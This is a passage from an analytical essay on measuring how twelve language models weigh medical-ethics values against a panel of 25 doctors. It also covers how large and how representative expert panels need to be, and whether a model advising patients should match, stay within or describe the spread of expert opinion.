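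All 25 doctors practised in the United States, mostly at academic medical centres, and they ranged from third-year residents to emeritus professors. They were unpaid and spent about an hour choosing one option in each case, without seeing the tags or one another's answers. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.244, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option received more than 70% of the votes.

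Twelve models answered each case ten times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 6,000 answers. Chandak and colleagues told the models to advise as an experienced physician and let them write freely. A smaller model then extracted the decision from each response, and a human reviewer agreed with its extraction in all 50 responses sampled.

### The models rarely changed their answers

The doctors' median entropy was 0.855, which is the entropy of an 18–7 vote. In half of the cases, the vote was between 22–3 and 16–9. The median entropy was zero for 11 of the 12 models, so each of these models gave ten identical answers on at least half of the cases. For a typical model, at least nine of the ten answers matched on 82% of cases.

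The little variation in the models' answers did not follow the doctors' disagreement. The rank correlation between a model's entropy and the panel's averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 for individual models. However, ten queries are too few to reliably detect small amounts of variation. A model that would give the other answer 5% of the time has a 60% chance of giving ten identical answers. The models therefore did not split roughly as the doctors did, but they may still be slightly sensitive to disagreement.

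### Turning choices into a value profile

To estimate priorities, Chandak and colleagues first turn the tags into numbers, with +1 for promotes, 0 for neutral and −1 for violates. They then subtract one option's numbers from the other's. In the psychiatric case, suppose for simplicity that discharge has the opposite tag from the hold on every value.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
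|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Discharge | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference, $\Delta$ | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |

Next, a logistic regression finds the weights that best predict one decision-maker's choices over all 50 cases. If $p_i$ is the probability of choosing the first option in case $i$, and $w_v$ is the weight on value $v$, then

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\sum_v w_v\,\Delta_{i,v}$$

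A positive weight on autonomy means the decision-maker tends to choose the option that is better for autonomy. There is no constant term because Chandak and colleagues randomised which option came first.

The weights have no natural scale, so a softmax turns them into shares that add up to one:

$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{w_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{w_u/T}}, \qquad T=0.262$$

These four shares are the value profile. For the panel's pooled votes, they are 44% autonomy, 29% beneficence, 15% nonmaleficence and 13% justice.

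One can run the calculation backwards to see what a profile implies for the psychiatric case. The panel's profile corresponds to a weight on beneficence that is 0.111 below the weight on autonomy. Nonmaleficence is 0.284 below autonomy and justice is 0.320 below it. The log-odds of a hold are therefore

$$2\,(-0.111-0.284+0.320)=-0.15$$

which is a probability of 46%. GPT-5.2's profile has only 6% autonomy and 68% beneficence. Its weights on beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice are 0.630, 0.179 and 0.221 above its weight on autonomy, so the log-odds are 1.18 and the probability of a hold is 76%. (If discharge were neutral on every value, the probabilities would be 48% and 64%.)

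These predictions are based only on the tags. The 76% figure for GPT-5.2 is closer to how often it would choose the equivalent option across many cases with the same tags. It would probably not recommend a hold for this particular patient 76% of the time, because it nearly always gives the same answer each time it is asked about the same case.

The softmax also makes differences look large, turning a gap of 0.630 between two of GPT-5.2's weights into an elevenfold gap between their shares. Chandak and colleagues chose $T$ by simulating 500 decision-makers with known priorities and picking the $T$ that best recovered those priorities. Even a simulated agent that cared only about autonomy would choose against it at least 12% of the time. A real decision-maker who follows one value more strictly than that agent gets larger weights and a more lopsided profile, while an erratic one gets weights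 near zero and a profile near 25% for each value. A profile therefore reflects both what someone values and how reliably the tags predict their choices.

### How far is each doctor from the others?

As a reference for the distance between a model's profile and the panel's, Chandak and colleagues measured how far individual doctors were from their peers. They drew 25 doctors at random from the panel, with repeats allowed. For each doctor drawn, they fitted a pooled profile to the votes of the other doctors in the draw, then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that profile and the doctor's own.

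They repeated this 10,000 times, which gave 250,000 distances. The median distance was 0.053 and the 95th percentile was 0.1471. A model counts as an outlier if its distance from the panel's pooled profile is above 0.1471. Its p-value is the share of the doctors' distances that are at least as large as its own.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
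| Pooled panel | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% | 0.016 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Large | 22% | 33% | 21% | 24% | 0.043 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 0.093 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 46% | 16% | 26% | 0.094 | 0.19 |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17% | 27% | 16% | 40% | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| GLM 4.6 | 11% | 52% | 15% | 22% | 0.108 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19% | 67% | 6% | 8% | 0.109 | 0.14 |
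| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% | 0.128 | 0.095 |
| Kimi K2 | 7% | 59% | 17% | 18% | 0.149 | 0.045 |
| Sonar Pro | 13% | 16% | 32% | 39% | 0.150 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 8% | 43% | 9% | 40% | 0.167 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% | 0.176 | 0.0045 |

Eight models fell inside the range. The other four, Kimi K2, Sonar Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, each gave autonomy between 6% and 13%, compared with the panel's 44%.

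A small distance doesn't necessarily mean that a model weighs values as doctors do. Mistral Large came second, but its weights were statistically indistinguishable from equal ones. A profile that gives each value 25% is 0.043 from the panel's, which is closer than the median doctor's. A program that tossed a coin for every patient would have a nearly even profile and could easily pass.

### How secure is the verdict on the four outliers?

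The evidence that four of the twelve models are outliers is weaker than the split into eight and four suggests. With twelve tests, an outlier is more likely to appear by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual 5% cutoff by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042. The smallest p-value is GPT-5.2's 0.0045, so none of the four is statistically significant after the correction, though GPT-5.2 comes very close.

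The confidence intervals, which show how much a model's distance could change with a different selection of doctors, are also wide. GPT-5.2's interval runs from 0.140 to 0.216, which includes the 0.1471 threshold. The intervals for the other three outliers and for Claude Opus 4.5, which passed, also include the threshold, so five of the twelve models could plausibly fall on either side of it.

The threshold depends on very few people. All 250,000 distances come from 25 doctors, and the top 5% come mostly from the one or two most distant. In the published profiles, two doctors are about 0.14 from the pooled profile, or slightly further if their own votes are left out of it. One doctor's profile is 79% autonomy, and the other's is 64% beneficence, with almost no nonmaleficence or justice. Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro are only 0.002 and 0.003 beyond the threshold, so replacing either of these doctors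 could change the verdict on both models.

The Bonferroni correction, however, is for testing whether any particular model is an outlier. If all twelve were like randomly chosen doctors, about 0.6 would be expected to fall outside a 5% cutoff, but four did. That would be very unlikely if the tests were independent, but they aren't, because every model is compared with the same panel and the models probably share a lot of training data. Still, the evidence that the models as a group differ from the doctors is stronger than the evidence that any particular model does.

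### Are the doctors really that far apart?

Some of the distance between doctors is noise. Each doctor answered only 50 questions, once each, so the standard error of a weight is at least 0.14, even if the two options in every case were directly opposed on that value. An error of that size can change the ratio between two shares in the profile by a factor of 1.7, so two doctors with identical priorities could easily end up with rather different profiles.

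This makes the expert range wide and the test weak. A model's true priorities would have to be far from the doctors' before the test could detect the difference. It doesn't make the comparison unfair, though, because a model that never changes its answers also supplies only about 50 decisions, however often it is asked.

Chandak and colleagues address the noise with a hierarchical model, which estimates all the decision-makers together and pulls uncertain profiles toward their group's average. With this method, the doctors' range narrows and many more models fall outside it. The probability of being beyond the doctors' 95th percentile is above 97% for the original four outliers. It is between 88% and 94% for four models that passed the first test (Ernie 4.5 VL, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5). It is 71% for DeepSeek Chat, 62% for Qwen 3 Max, 39% for Mistral Large and 3% for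 Gemini 3 Pro.

These probabilities likely overstate the case. The hierarchical model uses ten answers per case from each language model but only one from each doctor, so it pulls the doctors' profiles more strongly toward their average, as Chandak and colleagues point out. It also treats ten repetitions of a fixed answer as independent evidence, making the language models' profiles look more certain than they are. The two analyses are best read as a lenient and a strict version of the same test. In both, Gemini 3 Pro is close to the doctors and the original four are far away, but the conclusion about "most models" depends on the statistical method.

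The doctors' average profile also changes in the hierarchical model, with 56% on autonomy instead of 44% and 5% on justice instead of 13%.

### A distance has no direction

A model that gives autonomy unusually low weight can be as far from the panel as a doctor who gives it unusually high weight, so a model can pass the test with priorities that no doctor on the panel holds.

Six of the twelve models have an autonomy share below 17%, the lowest among the 25 doctors. Four of the six are the outliers, but GLM 4.6 (11%) and Llama 4 Maverick (13%) passed. If the models' and doctors' autonomy shares followed the same distribution, the six lowest out of 37 would all be models about once in 2,500 times. That figure overstates the evidence, because the models aren't independent and autonomy stood out only after the results were known. But all twelve models are below the panel's 44%, with the highest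 at 31%.

The same problem affects the other values. Claude Opus 4.5 passed with a 53% share for nonmaleficence, although no doctor's share was above 38%. Qwen 3 Max passed with a higher share for beneficence than any doctor, and DeepSeek Chat passed with a higher share for justice than any doctor. Of the eight models inside the range, only Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large and Ernie 4.5 VL had all four shares between the doctors' lowest and highest.

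A new doctor might also break one of those limits. For each value, the chance that a 26th doctor would be the highest or lowest is 2 in 26, so the chance of this happening on at least one of the four values is at most 31%. At that rate, we would expect no more than four of the twelve models to break a limit, but nine did.

*What Does the AI Doctor Value?* said in its abstract that some models "significantly underweight patient autonomy", but the November abstract leaves this out. Leaving it out is partly justified, because the distance test doesn't test autonomy separately. But the low autonomy shares are the most striking pattern in the data, and a test designed for them would be more informative than an overall distance. An evaluator could report where each model ranks among the doctors on each value.

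### What if the tags are wrong?

Every profile depends on the tags, and doctors don't fully agree on those either. Eight physicians tagged the 50 cases again, with two or three working independently on each case. Two physicians chose the same tag 59% of the time, and the physicians matched the original tag 70% of the time. Most disagreements (83%) were over whether an option affected a value at all, rather than whether it promoted or violated that value.

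Chandak and colleagues then recalculated the profiles using the physicians' majority tag wherever there was one. This changed only 9.5% of the 400 tags. More than a third had no majority and kept their original value, so the results probably depend on the tags more than this check shows.

Even so, half of the models ended up with a different top value, and only two of the twelve kept all four values in the same order. The ranking of models by distance from the panel was more stable, with 59 of the 66 pairs of models staying in the same order (Kendall's tau = 0.788). Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still closest to the doctors, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still furthest away.

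The researchers also tested the effect of randomly resetting some tags to neutral. Resetting 5% changed the average share by 2.3 percentage points, and resetting 30% changed it by 7.5 points. Changes of that size are too small to erase the contrast between 6% and 44% on autonomy, but they could easily reverse smaller differences, such as Gemini 3 Pro's 36% for beneficence and 31% for autonomy.

The regression itself matters less. Two other ways of stabilising the estimates left the profiles almost unchanged, provided the adjustment was mild.

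### Do the models respond to the patient's values or to the wording?

A profile would mean little if a model's answer depended on incidental phrasing. Chandak and colleagues tested for this in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They isolated the phrases in each case that expressed a value, such as a patient's stated preference, and had them reworded to varying degrees. They also reversed the meaning of these phrases, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other.

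When a model saw the original case again, it departed from its usual answer about 3% of the time. When the researchers reworded phrases, the average rate stayed below 9%, however heavy the rewording, and did not differ statistically significantly from the rate for the original cases. The rate rose sharply when they reversed the phrases.

So these models, including GPT-5.2 with its 6% on autonomy, do respond to what patients want and to the other values at stake. A low share means that other values tend to outweigh autonomy, not that autonomy has no effect on the model's answers. The check on wording is slightly less reassuring than the significance test suggests, because the answer probably never changed in most cases, and a rank-based test could then miss a few cases where rewording made a large difference. Two of the three models in the check were also newer versions of those in the main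 comparison.

### What the written explanations contain

A model that always recommends the hold may still explain the hold's downsides. Chandak and colleagues therefore examined the visible text of the responses, leaving out sentences that only restated the case. They used another model, GPT-4.1 mini, to mark which of the four values each remaining sentence discussed.

The coverage score is the share of the relevant values that a response mentions. It is calculated separately for the values that favour each option, and the two results are averaged. In the psychiatric case, beneficence and nonmaleficence favour the hold, while autonomy and justice favour discharge. A response that mentioned every value except justice would score 1 for the hold and 0.5 for discharge, an average of 0.75. A response that mentioned only beneficence and nonmaleficence would average 0.5.

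The models averaged 0.86, so they usually mentioned values on both sides. This is fairly good evidence of Overton pluralism in the explanations, even though the recommendations hardly varied. But the score may be somewhat too high. Two reviewers each accepted about 86% of the value labels they checked, and the rejected ones included labels on routine follow-up plans and plain clinical facts. The reviewers didn't look for values that GPT-4.1 mini had missed, which would make the score too low.

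A second score, emphasis, is based on the relative amount of text a response spends on each value, rather than just whether it mentions the value. It averaged 0.61, so models discussed some of the relevant values at much greater length than others. Models may well dwell on the values behind their own recommendation, as an earlier version of the paper inferred from this score, but the score can't show this because its formula doesn't include which option the model recommended.

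### Are the models as varied as the doctors?

If every model had the same priorities, a patient who asked a second model would get no real second opinion. Chandak and colleagues tested for this by comparing the average divergence between pairs of models with that between pairs of doctors. The averages differed by only 0.014, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.69), but the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the two groups are equally varied.

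The models' decisions look less varied than their profiles. Any two models chose the same option in 60% to 92% of the cases, while any two doctors did so in 38% to 82%. Models can agree on many cases and still have different profiles, because the regression depends on which cases they disagree about. But patients receive only the recommendation, and a second model is less likely than a second doctor to give them a different one. Agreement between a model and a doctor ranged from 28% to 76%, so some pairs agreed less often than they would have if one of them had chosen at random.

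### A newer model moves inside the range

The original twelve models answered in January 2026. In July, Chandak and colleagues put the same cases to GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. It was even more consistent, giving the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 92% of the cases, compared with 80% for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.6 Sol passed the test that GPT-5.2 had failed, although their usual recommendations differed on only six of the 50 cases. Its distance from the panel was 0.141, just inside the threshold, with a p-value of 0.065 and an interval from 0.112 to 0.174. Chandak and colleagues take this as support for treating a profile as specific to one version of a model, which seems right. It also shows that a small change can be enough for a model to pass. GPT-5.6 Sol put 69% of its weight on beneficence, slightly more than GPT-5.2 had, and its 12% for autonomy was still lower than any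 panel doctor's.

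## How many experts are needed, and what does pooling them hide?

Another 25 doctors would probably not split exactly 14–11 over the psychiatric patient. If the panel were a random sample of doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would hold the patient would run from about 37% to 73%. The vote therefore shows that doctors are divided, but not which side is larger.

If doctors as a whole are evenly split, the share of a panel of $n$ experts on either side will differ from 50% by roughly $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on average, so halving the error takes four times as many experts.

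| Experts | Average miss in the share | Average entropy (true value: 1) | Chance that nobody gives an answer that 10% of doctors support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 59% |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.99 | Under 0.01% |

Small panels understate entropy. Entropy is highest at an even split, so a chance departure from even in either direction lowers it. An evaluator who compared five doctors with 100 runs of a model could conclude that the model's answers vary more than the doctors' do, even if both had the same underlying probabilities.

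Sampling error also makes a perfect model appear to differ from the experts. A model that gave each answer exactly as often as doctors in general would still be 0.19 away from panels of five, on average. Averaging over 500 cases makes this figure more stable but doesn't shrink it, because distances are never negative and misses in opposite directions can't cancel. A model that always answered 60–40 would get the same average score, so the test could not distinguish the two models.

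With two options, an evaluator can correct for this by squaring the gap between the panel's share $\hat p$ and the model's share $q$ and subtracting the part expected from chance:

$$(\hat p-q)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

For a 50–50 model and the 14–11 vote, this is 0.0036 − 0.0103 = −0.0067. The negative result means the gap is smaller than chance alone would usually produce. The corrected value varies too much to interpret for one case, but over many cases it averages out to the true squared gap.

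Older advice allows smaller panels. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) collected about 1,000 labels per item and found that labels from 15 or 20 random crowd workers came close to the full distribution. Those labels were meant for training a program, which can average out errors over many items. On a single evenly divided case, a panel of 20 still misses the true split by about 9 percentage points on average.

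### Comparing one half of the panel with the other

Even a perfect model is some distance from a panel, so an evaluator needs a split-half baseline to show what distance to expect from people. The evaluator divides the panel in half at random, measures the distance between the halves on every case, and averages over many such divisions.

When 25 doctors are almost evenly divided, the shares in random halves of 12 and 13 differ by about 0.16, whereas the shares in two full panels of 25 would differ by only 0.11, because smaller groups give noisier shares. The evaluator should therefore compare the model with one of the halves, since the full panel would be a less noisy reference than the one each half of the doctors is compared with.

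Even then, the baseline is lenient. A perfect model would be 0.11 from the half with 12 doctors, closer than the other half is, because the evaluator can query a model often enough to remove nearly all the sampling error from its answers. A model whose true split was wrong by about 13 percentage points would be about as far from those 12 doctors as the other half of the panel is.

The same precaution applies to estimates of the best score a model could achieve. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that ceiling from one group of annotators and scores classifiers against a separate group, so that the ceiling doesn't reflect the chance quirks of one set of answers. If a classifier beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper treats the result as possible evidence of leaked test data or a faulty comparison rather than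 superhuman performance.

For correlations, there is a standard way to estimate how reliable the full panel is from its halves, the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac{2r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

*The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and language models understand concepts, applies the Spearman-Brown formula to 1,000 random splits of about 30 raters per concept. The estimated reliability for abstract words was 0.909, which implies a correlation of about 0.83 between halves. The formula does not work for distances such as total variation.

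Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, used a split-half baseline for a difficult labelling task. Trained student assistants read passages from speeches and decided whether each expressed solidarity with migrants, anti-solidarity, both or neither. They also chose among four kinds of solidarity and four kinds of anti-solidarity, for ten labels in all. For passages with at least three human answers, the researchers randomly split the human answers into halves ten times and averaged the distance between the halves. They also built an ensemble of three open models, with one vote each per passage.

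| Comparison | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the annotators with the other | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Three-model ensemble with people | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Single models with people | 0.57–0.59 | 0.48–0.50 |
| Predictions shuffled between passages, with people | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ensemble's distance of 0.49 from people would look poor on its own, but it is only 0.04 above the baseline of 0.45, which is how far people are from one another. Much of that 0.45 is probably sampling error, because each half had only one to three people. Even with just two options, two pairs of people from the same evenly divided population differ by 0.375 on average. A model can therefore come close to a baseline set by a tiny panel without being very accurate.

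The distances give only modest support to Kostikova and colleagues' conclusion that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement. Each model put all its weight on one label, so combining three models would probably have reduced the distance even if their disagreements had little to do with the annotators'. The models also made systematic errors, so similar distances can come from quite different mistakes. When the other annotators' consensus was "mixed", the remaining annotator agreed 42% of the time, while the ensemble chose "mixed" for only 31% of the passages that people had labelled that way. In 743 of the 1,112 cases where the ensemble departed from the human majority label, none of the three models had chosen that label.

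### More experts or more cases?

With a fixed number of expert judgments, an evaluator can ask many experts about a few cases or a few experts about many. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this to judging a restaurant by having a thousand people each try one meal or having 20 people all try the same 50 meals.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice with data from five labelling tasks. One simulated model drew its answers from the same distribution as the human answers, and a worse one mixed in 30% noise. They varied the total number of human answers and the number of raters per item, and looked for the smallest total at which a test could detect the difference between the two models at the 5% level. The table gives the best number of raters per item at that total.

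| Task | Total variation: answers needed | Raters per item | Majority-vote accuracy: answers needed | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1,000 | 120 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 500 | 80 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 1,000 | 140 | 2,500 | 2 |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 250 | 40 | 250 | 1 |
| Tweets about jobs, job changes | 250 | 240 | 500 | 100 |

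When the metric is accuracy, adding items mostly helps more than adding raters, because accuracy uses only the most popular answer. Total variation uses the share of raters who chose each answer, and a handful of raters is too few to estimate those shares precisely. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

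However, the best designs in the table are too extreme to copy. With 1,000 answers in total and 140 raters per item, a study can cover only seven items, and the design with 240 raters has just one. So few items are enough in the simulation because the worse model has the same kind of flaw on every item. A real model might match doctors on intensive care but differ from them on psychiatric holds, and seven cases could easily miss that. The simulation also gave each model as many answers per item as there were raters, so some of the benefit of extra raters may come from querying the models more often, which is cheap.

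The best design also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Pandita and colleagues got the narrowest confidence intervals for the difference between two models' total variation distances with one to eight raters per item, but larger groups were better for detecting a difference. A narrow interval from a small panel is less useful if the evaluator wants to know each model's distance, because sampling error inflates both distances.

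Other studies seem to disagree about how many raters are needed, largely because their aims differ. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) examines seven datasets and reports that as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons more reproducible at a fixed budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. That result helps with choosing the best system, but it is little help in deciding whether 25 doctors are enough to estimate a distribution.

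Each doctor also usually answers every case. If a panel includes several unusually cautious doctors, all 50 splits shift towards the hold together, so 1,250 answers from 25 doctors contain less information than 1,250 answers from different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on the chatbot safety data in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling whole raters. With 1,000 answers in total, the Jensen–Shannon distance then worked best with 100 raters per item, compared with 40 when they ignored who gave which answer.

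For comparing distributions, these results favour a larger panel over a longer list of cases, as long as the cases still cover the subject. Chandak and colleagues collected 1,250 judgments from 25 doctors on 50 dilemmas. Five doctors on 250 dilemmas would have provided the same number, but the average error in the share of doctors choosing each option would have been up to 0.19 instead of 0.08. With 125 doctors on ten dilemmas, that error would have been below 0.04. However, ten decisions are far too few to estimate a doctor's value profile, and even with 50, the profiles were noisy enough to widen the expert range.

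### Errors that cancel

A larger panel does nothing about errors that disappear when an evaluator pools different groups. In the reversal example from Wu and Bodhwani, mentioned in the introduction, the errors for the two groups have opposite signs and cancel completely. If the groups are equal numbers of ward psychiatrists (80% for the hold) and other psychiatrists (20%), and the model gets them backwards, the pooled distance is

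$$\left|\,0.5\,(0.2-0.8)+0.5\,(0.8-0.2)\,\right| = |-0.3+0.3| = 0$$

In general, the pooled distance can't be larger than the weighted average of the group distances, but it can be much smaller. If the panel had 20 ward psychiatrists and five others, the same model's pooled distance would be 0.36, so an unbalanced panel would reveal part of the error by accident.

A model that answered 50–50 regardless of which group it was supposed to represent would also match the balanced panel exactly, despite being 0.3 away from each group.

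Reporting the groups separately solves this problem but increases the sampling error. If each group is evenly split, the estimated split is off by about 0.11 on average for groups of 12 or 13, and by 0.19 for groups of five. A panel of 25 could reveal a 60-point reversal between two groups but could not reliably show a 10-point difference. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the size of every group and including questions on which the groups agree, because a model that produces differences on those questions is amplifying stereotypes.

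A small overall distance can also hide a missing answer. In another of their examples, people split 70–20–10 across three answers and a model splits 70–30–0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the third answer, which one person in ten chose.

### Predicting or replacing individual experts

Since expert time is scarce, an evaluator might ask each doctor about some of the cases and have a program predict their answers to the rest. The predictions would probably be worst for doctors with unusual views. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, used 46 datasets to test 15 algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings. They scored each annotator by how often others rated the same text differently.

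An annotator's squared prediction error, measured as a fraction of the scale's squared range, rose by 0.025 (95% confidence interval: 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, that adds 250 to the mean squared error. The number of ratings an annotator had given made no significant difference, so collecting more answers from a dissenter may not help much.

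Some of this is expected, because a program that leans towards the average will do worse on people far from it, and a careless annotator both disagrees more and is harder to predict. The study doesn't separate careless annotators from principled dissenters. Either way, predicted answers are a poor substitute for asking the doctors who disagree, and a panel completed with predictions could look more united than it is.

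Replacing one expert's detailed scores with a colleague's causes a similar problem. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with MultiPref, a dataset in which people compared AI responses on several criteria and also overall. The paper counts a response as the winner if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The winner differed from a rater's overall choice in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when the researchers used that rater's own scores, but the rate rose to 28.8% when they substituted the average of other raters' scores.

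The raters must have disagreed about which response was better on particular criteria. Averaging doesn't explain the higher disagreement, because substituting a single other rater's scores also raised it, by 29.4 percentage points on a set of 2,175 comparisons. Different weights on the criteria can't explain it either, because the rule gives no verdict when one response is better on some criteria and worse on others. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, since people who already prefer a response may adjust their detailed scores to fit, which would make the 0.6% artificially low.

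This matters for any method that applies one set of tags to every doctor, as the value profiles of Chandak and colleagues do. Two doctors might both put the patient's good first but choose differently because only one thinks a hold serves it. With shared tags, they would appear to have different priorities. Asking each doctor to tag the options after choosing would help separate disagreements about priorities from disagreements about what is good for the patient, but it would take more of their time.

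### Who joins the panel?

The sampling error calculations above assume a random sample, but expert panels are seldom random. The 25 doctors recruited by Chandak and colleagues were a convenience sample, people who were easy to reach and willing to take part. Doctors who give an unpaid hour to a study of medical ethics and AI may differ from those who decline.

Recruiting more people in the same way doesn't remove this bias. Suppose doctors are split equally between academic centres and elsewhere, and that 40% of those at academic centres and 60% of the others would hold the patient. The true share is 50%, but a panel drawn 80% from academic centres will average 44%. The chance error falls from about 8 points with 25 doctors to about 1 point with 1,000, but the bias stays at 6 points.

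Reweighting can correct a known imbalance at the cost of precision. If a panel has 20 academic doctors and five others, each of the five must count four times as much to give the groups equal influence. A common formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, with weights $w$, is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{40^2}{100}=16$$

The reweighted panel is therefore about as precise as an unweighted panel of 16. Reweighting also assumes that the five doctors are typical of everyone they represent, which is a strong assumption for such a small group. Chandak and colleagues did not reweight their panel by specialty, region, type of practice or training in ethics.

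Specialty is especially hard to account for because their dilemmas cover critical care, palliative care, transplants, reproductive medicine, psychiatry, paediatrics, genetics and infectious diseases. A panel of 25 doctors spread evenly over these eight fields would have only about three specialists in each. If a field is evenly divided on a case, the share of three specialists who choose an option will differ from the share in the whole field by 0.25 on average. A separate panel of 25 for each field would need 200 doctors. A mixed panel is reasonable for questions about how doctors in general weigh values, but a hospital would probably learn more about the psychiatric hold from the emergency physicians and psychiatrists who make that decision.

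A panel from one country also has limited use elsewhere. Both options in each dilemma had to be legally defensible where the case takes place, and a hold that is lawful in Pennsylvania may not be lawful in another country. Testing a model for use in several countries would therefore require rewriting some cases and recruiting new doctors. Patients might also belong on the panel, but they would form another group that needs enough members for its results to be reported separately.

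All this takes a lot of expert time. If each doctor spends an hour, one panel of 25 takes 25 hours, and eight specialist panels of that size in each of four countries would take 800 hours. Preparing the cases also takes time. Chandak and colleagues had 287 draft cases that passed their automated checks, but physicians had time to review only 110.

An evaluator could save time by asking ten doctors about every case, then recruiting more only for the cases that divide them. The evaluator should measure the final split using only the later doctors' answers, because cases chosen for a close early vote will tend to look more divided in that vote than they really are.

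## Should a model match the spread, stay within it or describe it?

Knowing how doctors divide on a case doesn't determine what a model should tell the next patient. Suppose that in another psychiatric emergency, 14 of 20 doctors advise a hold and six advise discharge. A model could recommend the hold to a random 70% of the people who ask and discharge to the rest. It could give everyone the same defensible answer, such as the hold. Or it could explain both options and help the person choose.

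### Matching the doctors' shares

Matching keeps both kinds of advice in use. If holds later turned out to harm patients like this one, a model that always recommended them would have given bad advice to all of them, while a matching model would have given it to 70%. Variation also helps researchers discover such mistakes. The Pennsylvania study by Emanuel and colleagues depended on variation between physicians.

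The drawback is that the advice a patient gets depends on chance. Someone who asked twice about the same case would have a 42% chance of getting two different recommendations. Chance already plays a part in medicine, since treatment can depend on which physician is on duty. But that physician can usually give a reason for preferring the hold, whereas there is no such reason for a recommendation drawn at random.

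Matching is also a poor way to give people advice that fits their own values. Suppose patients divide as the doctors do, so that 70% would favour the hold after thinking it over and 30% would favour discharge. Always recommending the hold gives 30% of patients advice that conflicts with their values. Matching does so for 42%. It recommends each option to the right proportion of patients, but it recommends discharge to some who would favour the hold and the hold to some who would favour discharge. Matching would do better than always recommending the hold only if most patients favoured discharge.

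These problems don't arise when a model is used to predict a population instead of advising its members. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations and testing surveys. A hospital that wants to forecast how its doctors will react to a new guideline needs the 70–30 split, so a model that always answered "hold" would be useless to it. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a model that matches the spread repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that randomness is undesirable where a system must be tightly controlled.

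Choosing at random can also be fair when two patients have equal claims to the last bed, which may be why people in the kidney study often chose to flip a coin. But such a lottery decides who gets something scarce, not which treatment is better for a patient.

### Giving everyone the same answer

A consistent model treats like cases alike, so a hospital can check its answer in advance and know what later patients will hear. Consistency also suits an AI agent that has to act, such as one that assigns beds overnight. The agent can't both admit and discharge a patient, and its decisions would be hard to audit if they changed at random. When experts are as divided as they are here and there is time to wait, the agent should probably pass the decision to a person.

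But consistency applies one set of priorities to everyone. Chandak and colleagues call this the risk of a "deployment monoculture". Patients can sometimes choose another doctor or get a second opinion, and doctors discuss cases with colleagues, but someone who relies on one chatbot has no similar protection. If the model always recommends the hold, its users will never hear the advice that six of the 20 doctors would have given.

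Chandak and colleagues cite research that found physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment to be the strongest single predictor of regional differences in American health spending, ahead of patients' preferences and financial incentives. A widely used model with a fixed preference for aggressive treatment could raise costs wherever people followed it, although Chandak and colleagues did not measure this.

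### Explaining both options

When a model describes the spread of expert opinion, the person who has to live with the result can weigh the options. Two patients can read the same explanation and choose differently because one fears confinement more and the other fears being alone at home. This is the main reason to prefer description for medical advice. Sorensen and colleagues also favour it for advice in general, because it encourages people to deliberate.

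The weakness of describing the spread is that the decision may go unmade. A patient choosing between two cancer treatments can often take a week to think. In the psychiatric case, someone has to act that night, and the doctors are considering a hold partly because they doubt that the patient can decide safely. A description might then be more useful to the doctor than to the patient.

Describing both sides can also create a false balance. Two paragraphs of equal length would make a 24–1 vote look like an even split. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. An evaluator with panel data can easily check whether a statement such as "Fourteen of 20 doctors advised a hold" is accurate.

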